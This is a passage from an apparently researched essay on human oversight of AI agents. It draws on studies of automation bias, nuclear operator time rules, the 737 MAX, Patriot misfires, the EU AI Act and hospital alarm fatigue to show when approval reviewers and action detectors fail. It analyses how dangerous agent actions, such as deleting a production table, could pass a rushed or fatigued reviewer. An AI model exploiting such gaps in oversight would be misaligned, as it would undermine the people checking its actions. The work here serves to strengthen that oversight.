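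Automation bias errors did not become more common under time pressure, however. The researchers counted cases in which an expert started on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, then moved to the wrong side along with a mistaken AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both conditions. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each condition and standard deviations near 20, that difference may be due to chance.

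The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the radiologists' results. Some experts would also have changed their minds on a second look without AI, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task alone. On average, the AI moved the experts' estimates closer to the truth, but it moved them across the 25% threshold in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times.

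Several other experiments support the distinction between reliance and automation bias. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a face recognition system most when they had the least time, but they were not significantly more likely to accept its errors. The system made few errors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets with a simulated drone, and those under time pressure depended more on an automated aid. This dependence improved their performance when the aid was reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

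Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, found clearer harm from time pressure. Participants accepted or rejected a system's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and did so less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. More information about the system's reasoning improved their accuracy but did not remove the effect of the shorter limit, and reading an explanation uses some of the limited time.

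In a military experiment, a limit of 4 seconds instead of 15 had no detectable effect on decisions. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers to decide whether a simulated drone should attack. They expected participants to rely more on an AI's advice under the shorter limit, but the only significant effect they report on the share of attacks came from the type of scenario. The share of attacks is a crude measure of reliance, because an AI that recommends attack in some scenarios and restraint in others could change many decisions without changing the total. Participants did report feeling slightly less responsible with 4 seconds, at 70.8 instead of 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100.

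*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. Most experiments on reliance support that claim. The evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's errors is weaker, and the results depend a good deal on how often the machine is wrong and when people see its advice.

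### Who answers first

Time pressure can even reduce reliance on AI when people first answer on their own. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants give their own answer, see the AI's suggestion and then make a final decision, and varied the time for each phase separately. Participants with longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

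The accumulation model can explain this. A deadline gives people less time to move away from their starting point, which is the machine's advice if they see it first and their own view if they answer before seeing it.

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested the effect of giving people a system's advice before or after their own inspection of luggage X-rays. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect the images. When the advice came first, the shorter limit lowered performance with or without the system. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit lowered performance only for people working without the system. In both orders, person and system together mostly did worse than the system alone.

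In the second alien experiment, people under time pressure who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice repeated 44% of its bad recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice first. But they spent 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. The extra time may be most worthwhile for people who rely heavily on the AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues found that the half of participants who overrelied most scored 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it first.

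Even with this order, people may only glance at the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants typically spent about 4 seconds on their second decision, and took only about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This saves time when both are right, but if the person and the AI make the same mistake, it will probably go unnoticed.

A reviewer who has run out of time can also say "I don't know", which may be the most useful answer available, but AI advice seems to make people less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice lowered the rate at which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. It also lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 points and made people more confident. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the effects on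 withholding judgement or on correct answers. The experiment did not vary time, so we don't know whether a deadline would make people even less willing to withhold judgement.

### When a fast answer is a good one

Some people decide very well in seconds. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they had rarely compared options. In his *recognition-primed decision* model, a commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, which brings to mind what to expect next and what usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that response, and considers a second option only if a problem appears.

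In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant ordered a crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant did not know the fire was in the basement, but the room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have made it. In terms of the accumulation model, experience lets a person gather more evidence each second, so an expert can reach a high threshold while a novice is still working out what to look at.

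In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors of intuition, argue that such judgements deserve trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also warn that feeling confident is a poor sign of being right. The pathologists' results fit that warning, since the experts were more confident with the AI's help, and higher confidence went with greater reliance on it.

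Experience gives some protection against a machine's mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a measure of how far the AI misled people about ear infections was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work, where values above 1 mean that the AI drew people towards wrong diagnoses. But the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

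The two conditions are more useful than a job title for judging which requests a person can answer quickly. The owner of the customer table may have restarted the same service hundreds of times and seen within a minute whether it worked, so a quick answer about another restart is probably a good one. The same owner may have deleted only a handful of production tables, and would learn of a mistake only when the billing run failed weeks later. Years in the job don't make up for skipping the four minutes of checking on that request.

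## When do safety rules refuse to count on a human response?

In Britain, a nuclear reactor's safety systems should keep it safe for about 30 minutes before anyone in the control room has to act. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains this rule and its exceptions.

### Half an hour without operators

If a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically. It should also have enough capacity to work for half an hour without a human response, for example a tank that holds enough cooling water for the whole period.

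The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without yet knowing what has happened. A crew that has five minutes to respond could also take the wrong action in that time, so the rule guards against poor responses as well as late ones. The 30 minutes does not come from measurements of how long operators need, which would vary with the plant and the event.

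For the same reason, ONR limits what operators can do early on. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. A similar design for the database agent would let the owner stop a deletion at any time, but would accept an approval only after the owner has had enough time to check the table.

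The clock starts when the control room receives the signal. Counting in minutes from then, let $t_{\text{ready}}$ be the time at which the crew has diagnosed the fault and planned a response, $t_{\text{act}}$ the time the response takes, and $T_{\text{last}}$ the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still keep the plant safe. A design may count on the crew only if

$$\max(30,\ t_{\text{ready}}) + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{last}}$$

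Suppose a crew is ready after 12 minutes, needs 5 minutes to start some pumps, and must have them running by minute 33. The pumps would start at minute 17, with 16 minutes to spare. However, the rule doesn't let the designer count on any crew work before minute 30, so the designer must assume the pumps start at minute 35, which is too late. The designer has to automate the pumps or add enough water to extend the deadline.

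The 18 minutes between the crew being ready and the rule letting them act provide a margin, since the estimate of 12 minutes could be wrong and some crews will be much slower than average. If the estimate were 40 minutes, the rule would add no time, because the crew's work would start at minute 40 anyway.

Other regulators also use 30 minutes, but slightly differently. The association of Western European nuclear regulators starts the clock at the fault, so if the fault takes five minutes to show up in the control room, operators are guaranteed only 25 minutes. It lets a plant count on earlier action if the plant can justify it, with written procedures that crews regularly practise in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for control rooms and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

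### When a person may respond sooner

ONR accepts that 30 minutes can be far too cautious for simple tasks. Its example is a crane driver, who may count as a safeguard within a much shorter time. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the response is always to stop the crane. ONR also wants the person to get clear feedback that the action has worked and to have no competing demands.

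The exception applies because the crane driver has little to work out before responding, not because crane drivers rarely make mistakes. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, cite a review of crane operations at American nuclear plants in which human performance played a part in 73% of incidents on average.

Someone ready to press a stop button while watching an agent is in much the same position as the crane driver, as long as stopping is safe and the agent isn't deleting hundreds of files a second. Deciding whether to approve the deletion of the customer table is very different, because the owner has to investigate first and either answer could be wrong.

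The 30-minute rule covers the faults that a plant's designers plan for, not more severe accidents. For those accidents, ONR still wants inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution, because operators know such events only from exercises and limited simulator models. Plants built before the rule may rely on operators acting sooner, but their owners have to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable and leave a margin for slow responses.

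### Why the United States closed the question

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a time criterion for operator actions but did not adopt one. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, the issue dates from 1978, when some reactors relied on operators to switch the source of emergency cooling water before a tank ran dry. In a 1982 assessment, NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000.

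Those assumptions favour automation, but the staff estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million across 143 plants and remove less than 3% of the public's radiation risk. That benefit looks too low. The staff attributed 56,000 man-rem (radiation dose summed over the population) to operators in the early period, and assumed that half of the operators' early actions would become automatic. That should remove nearly 28,000 man-rem, but their figure was 2,800, apparently because they multiplied by the operators' 10% share of early actions twice. They warned that a proper analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 or 100.

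In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It cited better training on plant-specific simulators, better emergency procedures and a completed safety examination of every plant. These could reduce operators' mistakes, but none gives operators more time.

American designers did have an industry standard for the same decision. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out how to determine whether operators could perform a safety action or it had to be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper, describes its criteria as simple timing requirements with conservative margins, meant for early design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and keep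 track of the time limits on manual actions. Keeping track matters because a time a crew achieved in a test may no longer hold after the staff or the controls change.

### Failure as a function of minutes

A fixed period treats minute 29 and minute 31 as completely different, although a crew's chances hardly change between them. A *time-reliability curve* instead gives the probability that people have still not diagnosed a problem after a given number of minutes. The best-known one comes from the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories completed in 1983. Their standard curve, for a control-room crew facing a single abnormal event, has these values:

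| Minutes since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 |

One crew in 100 would fail to diagnose the event if given 20 minutes, and one in 1,000 would fail if given 30. Crews would need an hour to match the one failure in 10,000 that the NRC's staff assumed for automatic controls. The curve covers only the diagnosis, so crews could still make a mistake when carrying out the response.

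These figures, given as powers of ten, are much less certain than they look. In a 2006 review of such methods, the NRC described the handbook's curves as based on expert judgement. Its other main complaint was that analysts apply a single curve to all conditions and have only a few factors for adjusting it. As a result, a familiar fault that sets off one clear alarm can get the same starting value as an obscure fault that sets off fifty.

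Experiments could replace some of that judgement, and one of the methods in the NRC's review does use crews' times in simulators. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in 1,000 fails, researchers would need about 3,000 simulator runs without a failure for each kind of event. The NRC points out that testing every action of interest is impracticable. As a result, there is least evidence for the right-hand end of the curve, which designers most want to rely on.

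A later method, SPAR-H, makes time one of eight factors. As Kelly and Boring's worksheets show, an analyst starts with a 0.01 probability of failing to diagnose the event and multiplies it by a number for each factor. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, extreme stress by 5 and a poor interface by 10. If at least three factors make things worse, the analyst converts their combined multiplier $M$ into a probability that cannot exceed 1:

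$$P = \frac{0.01\,M}{0.01\,(M-1)+1}$$

With all three of those problems together, $M$ is 500 and the crew fails 83% of the time. Extra time multiplies the probability by 0.1, so a crew that has it fails 5% of the time under the same stress and with the same interface. With extra time and no other problems, the failure rate is 0.1%. In this method, extra time greatly reduces failures but doesn't make up for a screen that people can't understand.

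SPAR-H gives no credit for extra diagnosis time unless the total exceeds 30 minutes. A reviewer who normally needs three minutes and has ten would get the same score as one who has exactly three. That seems too strict for a simple approval, but it is consistent with ONR's rule. The multipliers are no more certain than the older curve, since they apparently come from reviews of past events and comparisons with existing methods.

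### The 737 MAX

American aviation guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" after some control failures. Boeing made this assumption for MCAS, software in the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

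*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger from MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the design requirements are, so the assumption about pilots also affected how much protection the software needed.

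Boeing did test in a simulator whether pilots recognised the problem. It moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the controls become heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not include the fault that would set MCAS off, so almost nothing else was happening at the time. In the real flights, the same bad sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit did not match.

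The pilots in both accidents responded quickly. The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first automatic nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 such movements in six minutes. But MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction, so to stop it the pilots had to use a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The Ethiopian crew used them after the second movement, when the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before the crash.

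Someone who timed only the first touch of the controls, as many driving studies do, would have judged these responses adequate. The hard part was working out which of several procedures mattered most. The day before, a different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault, gone through three checklists, for airspeed, altitude and the stabiliser, and landed safely. But the design depended on nearly every crew finding the right procedure in time, so one crew's success doesn't show that Boeing's assumption was reasonable.

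The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It left analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. In seven recommendations, it said that manufacturers should account for every alert that a failure can produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots may not respond as assumed. It also said that the regulator should develop validated ways to test such assumptions, and require aircraft systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

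British nuclear inspectors and American aviation officials drew nearly opposite conclusions about the first moments after a failure. An aircraft cannot always wait 30 minutes, but a short deadline is not evidence that people can meet it. If they can't, engineers have to make the failure less harmful or less likely. Boeing's later update to MCAS added layers of protection. A company testing its approval requests should include the other alerts and messages that reviewers would receive during a real incident.

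### Patriot in 2003

In the Boeing case, designers relied on people to correct a machine, and the American Patriot air-defence system created a similar problem with weapons. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

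In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator intervenes. This veto window can last only seconds when a missile is incoming. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An operator with that training, a few seconds and little outside information has almost no basis for a veto.

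Firing by default makes most sense under heavy missile attack, when a late decision could kill many people. But the task force counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the war and only nine ballistic missile engagements. With so many friendly flights, even a system that very rarely misclassified aircraft was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would help only if they also had the time and information to use it.

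### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify a response time. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

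These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that tidies a company's own database would usually fall into neither category, so Article 14 would probably do little to help the owner of the customer table.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm the result separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't specify how much time they should be given to do this.

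There are good reasons not to set a single time threshold in a law that covers both job applications and industrial products. Even ONR doubts the value of its 30-minute threshold for simple facilities. Article 14 instead requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the person has no time for it, but without a stated test, a company can point to an override button and say it has complied.

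Companies could adopt the nuclear industry's method more easily than its specific number. A company would have to state how long a person has to act before the harm is done, measure how long reviewers take under realistic conditions, including the slow ones, and stop counting them as a safeguard if the margin is too small. For example, a recruiter might have one hour to check 600 automatic rejections before the system sends them, and need at least a minute to read each application. Even if the override button works, the recruiter can check at most 60 applications, which leaves at least 540 applicants with no human safeguard.

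## What do frequent alarms do to the people who must answer them?

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a detector checks each action before it runs. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 alarms for dangerous actions and about 100 for harmless ones. A reviewer who opens all 109 will find that about 11 out of 12 needed no response.

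This is a good detector. Most of its alarms are false because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones still adds up to a lot of alarms. If $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$r = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

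Catching all 10 dangerous actions would raise $r$ only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.09%. Safer agents would lower $r$ further, because if only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Security teams have the same problem on a larger scale. Software that screens a million harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises 100 false alarms a day.

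The detector is still very useful, because the reviewer can find nine dangerous actions by checking 109 actions instead of 10,000. But the company benefits only if the reviewer checks the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first.

### Two studies in a children's hospital

Much of the evidence on how people respond to frequent alarms comes from studies of nurses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, put cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as *actionable* if it led a clinician to intervene or consult a colleague, or should have. Of the 2,445 alarms about the patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on a general ward were not actionable.

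In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, so more than half of all such alarms were accurate but required no action. A better sensor would not have prevented them. Other hospitals have similar problems, though not always as severe. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of alarms requiring action ranged from under 1% to 36% across studies.

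Hospital staff often blame *alarm fatigue*, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action. To test for it, Bonafide and colleagues looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

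| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, time until nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 57.6 min |

On the ward, the slowest responses account for most of the difference. The median response time after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But in the busiest group, a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. As with drivers taking over from a car, the typical response time is a poor guide to the slow cases.

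This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it has other possible explanations. The study was too small to adjust for how ill the children were or how busy the nurses were. A nurse may also have had good reason not to hurry, for example after learning that a particular child's sensor kept slipping off.

The group's next study was larger and could adjust for many factors at once. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time this time. Other things made a large difference:

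| Faster responses | Slower responses | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | Alarm for another condition | 1.2 against 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient | Nurse with more than two patients | 3.5 against 10.6 min |
| Less than a year of experience | A year or more | 4.4 against 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | Earlier alarms had not | 5.5 against 10.7 min |
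| Patient under the complex care service | Other patients | 5.3 against 11.1 min |
| No family in the room | Family in the room | 6.3 against 11.7 min |

### Fatigue or sensible triage?

Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem, and hurry when the risk seems high. If so, taking ten minutes to answer a harmless alarm is not a failure, because a nurse who ran to 235 alarms to find one that mattered would have to neglect other patients.

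Most of the table fits this explanation. A parent beside the bed can call for help, and a child who has needed help once may need it again. Nurses in another study gave similar reasons. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers watched nine nurses for 61 hours. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room.

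The best way to tell fatigue from triage is to check how quickly people answer the alarms that matter. Fatigue from false alarms should slow responses to real ones too, whereas triage should slow only responses to alarms that seem unimportant. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses in the 2017 study answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average.

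That is good evidence for triage, but 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often nurses badly misjudge one. An average can also hide the most dangerous case, a real emergency that looks like the last twenty false alarms from the same bed.

The 2017 study does not rule out fatigue either. If years of false alarms slow everyone down, comparing one two-hour period with another won't reveal it. Nurses with at least a year of experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, perhaps because they were desensitised or because they were better at recognising harmless alarms. Response times also got slightly longer with each hour of a shift, which tiredness explains more easily than better judgement does.

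A third explanation is that nurses were busy. A nurse may be treating one patient when another's monitor sounds. Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found signs of this on an adult ward, according to the review by Paine and colleagues. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference, so the total workload may have caused the delay.

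These explanations have different practical consequences. If false alarms cause fatigue, removing them should speed up responses to the remaining alarms. If nurses are triaging well, removing false alarms mainly saves time, and removing the information they use to triage would be a mistake. If nurses are too busy, the hospital needs to hire more of them or give them less other work.

People can triage alarms only as well as their information allows. A nurse may know the child and who is in the room, and can recognise an alarm for a lethal rhythm. But a database owner who receives near-identical requests from an agent all day may know almost nothing about a request before opening it. The evidence about nurses is therefore a poor reason to expect that people with *approval fatigue* will still notice the request that matters.

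### When people cannot tell which alarms are real

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people respond to alarms when they have less information. In a laboratory, they gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% answered all or none.

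This habit, called *probability matching*, makes little sense if all the alarms look the same. Each is equally likely to be real, so if one is worth checking, they all are. Someone who loses $L$ by ignoring a real alarm and spends $c$ on each check should check every alarm if $rL > c$ and none otherwise, where $r$ is the probability that an alarm is real. In the example at the start, $r$ is about 0.083. If a missed deletion costs $100,000 and a check costs $5 of the owner's time, ignoring an alarm saves $5 but costs over $8,000 on average.

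A reviewer who nevertheless matched that 8.3% would check 9 of the 109 alarms. If the reviewer picked them at random, an average of 0.74 would be real. So although the detector would flag nine of the ten dangerous actions, the reviewer would usually stop one or none. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms this unreliable, so real reviewers might do better or worse.

The worst case is having to answer an alarm with no way to check it. In later laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data. A reviewer who can see within seconds whether anything still uses a table has less reason to guess.

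### Dangers that almost never appear

A reviewer who opens an alarm still has to recognise what is wrong, and people are worse at this when there is usually nothing to find. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like X-rays of airport baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked whether people had failed to see these targets or had just answered too quickly. Twenty people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

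| Share of images with a tool | Missed, with no chance to correct | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools. So they noticed most of the tools they had missed at first, but only after pressing the key for "no tool", the answer they had got used to giving.

An undo button could catch the same kind of slip in an approval request if the agent waits a few seconds before acting. It would not help a reviewer who never understood the danger. The experiment was also small, and participants averaged less than three seconds per image, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

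People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Some of the gap may come from lack of practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. A database owner who has never seen an agent try to delete the wrong table lacks practice in the same way.

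People seem to miss a smaller share of threats when they see threats more often. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment with simulated security cameras in which people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25. A company could imitate this by planting fake dangerous requests that cannot do any damage. Adding 20 of them to the 109 alarms would raise the share that called for a refusal from 8% to 22%. It would also take an hour and a half of the database owner's time, at four and a half minutes per request.

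### Why false alerts did little harm in air traffic control

False alarms do not always make people respond badly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were about to get too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and those facilities did not have more aircraft getting too close.

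Controllers often acted before the alert, so they must have noticed the problem themselves. They were already watching the traffic, and the alert was a backup. Most people who approve an AI agent's actions are doing something else when a request arrives, and would not have noticed the danger without the request.

The alerts in this study were also fairly reliable, with more than half being true, whereas only 1% of alarms on the children's ward were actionable. Other air traffic alerts are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling en-route traffic were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified as false 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a system covering upper airspace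 in West Africa.

Those 315 alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, so their number can't have overwhelmed the controllers. But anyone who assumed every alert was false would have been right more than 99% of the time. Having fewer alarms would do little for a system like this unless the remaining ones were also more believable.

### Limits on alarm rates in industry

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have guidelines for how many alarms an operator should get. The best known are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an engineering association's guide usually called EEMUA 191, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Many plants have gone far over the recommended rates, as the comparison in Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows:

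| | EEMUA's recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

An average of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes. At the power industry's peak of 350 in ten minutes, an operator gets a new alarm every 1.7 seconds and can't investigate any of them properly. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both guidelines, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

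The exact limits vary. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system vendor Emerson, lists a typical target of under 288 alarms per operator per day and calls for action above 432. It also recommends making only about 5% of alarms high priority, because the label doesn't help operators decide which alarms to answer first if most alarms have it.

These targets could help a company that runs AI agents spot an impossible workload. If the agents in the opening example take their 10,000 actions over 24 hours, the 109 alarms are within EEMUA's limit. If the agents finish in an hour, the reviewer gets about 18 alarms every ten minutes. Even one every ten minutes would be too many for the database owner, who would spend 45% of the day on alarms.

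But a plant could meet a rate limit with 144 false alarms a day. IChemE defines an alarm more narrowly, as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A plant that applied this definition strictly would record most of its harmless alarms in a log instead of alerting the operator.

### What happened when hospitals cut their alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by changing the limits at which monitors sound. In a randomised trial that Paine and colleagues describe, lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients also had significantly more episodes of low oxygen. With the lower limit, nurses get no warning while a patient's oxygen falls from 90% to 85%, when they might have prevented a worse drop.

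The researchers also calculated that alarms would have fallen by a similar amount if the monitor had kept the higher limit but waited 15 seconds before sounding. Many problems are brief and end without help. But the wait would also delay the alarm for every real emergency, including sudden, severe drops, leaving nurses 15 fewer seconds to respond.

Some changes seem to have a better balance of benefit and harm. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of alarm management in intensive care, describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson that adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43% with no reported loss of safety. Serious emergencies are rare, though, so only a large study could show with confidence that a new setting doesn't delay the response to a few of them.

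Staff can also adjust the limits for each patient, which makes sense because a small share of patients cause most of the alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports a trial in four pairs of hospital units. A coin flip decided which unit in each pair would use daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. In about a third of the cases where staff agreed on a change, they stopped monitoring the child, often because the child had recovered enough not to need it.

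The patients staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms a day afterwards. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since patients with many alarms who were not discussed had 38 fewer, leaving a difference of 97 a day. The total for the units did not fall, because staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day and new patients with many alarms kept arriving. The researchers estimated that discussions at that rate would remove about 5% of alarms on a unit with 1,200 a day. They recommend changing default settings and delays first, then discussing the patients who still have many alarms.

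For companies with many agents, the equivalent first step is to find the few rules that produce most of the requests. If half the requests come from an agent asking to delete its own temporary files, a standing permission to delete those files would halve the number people must review.

### Do people respond better to fewer alarms?

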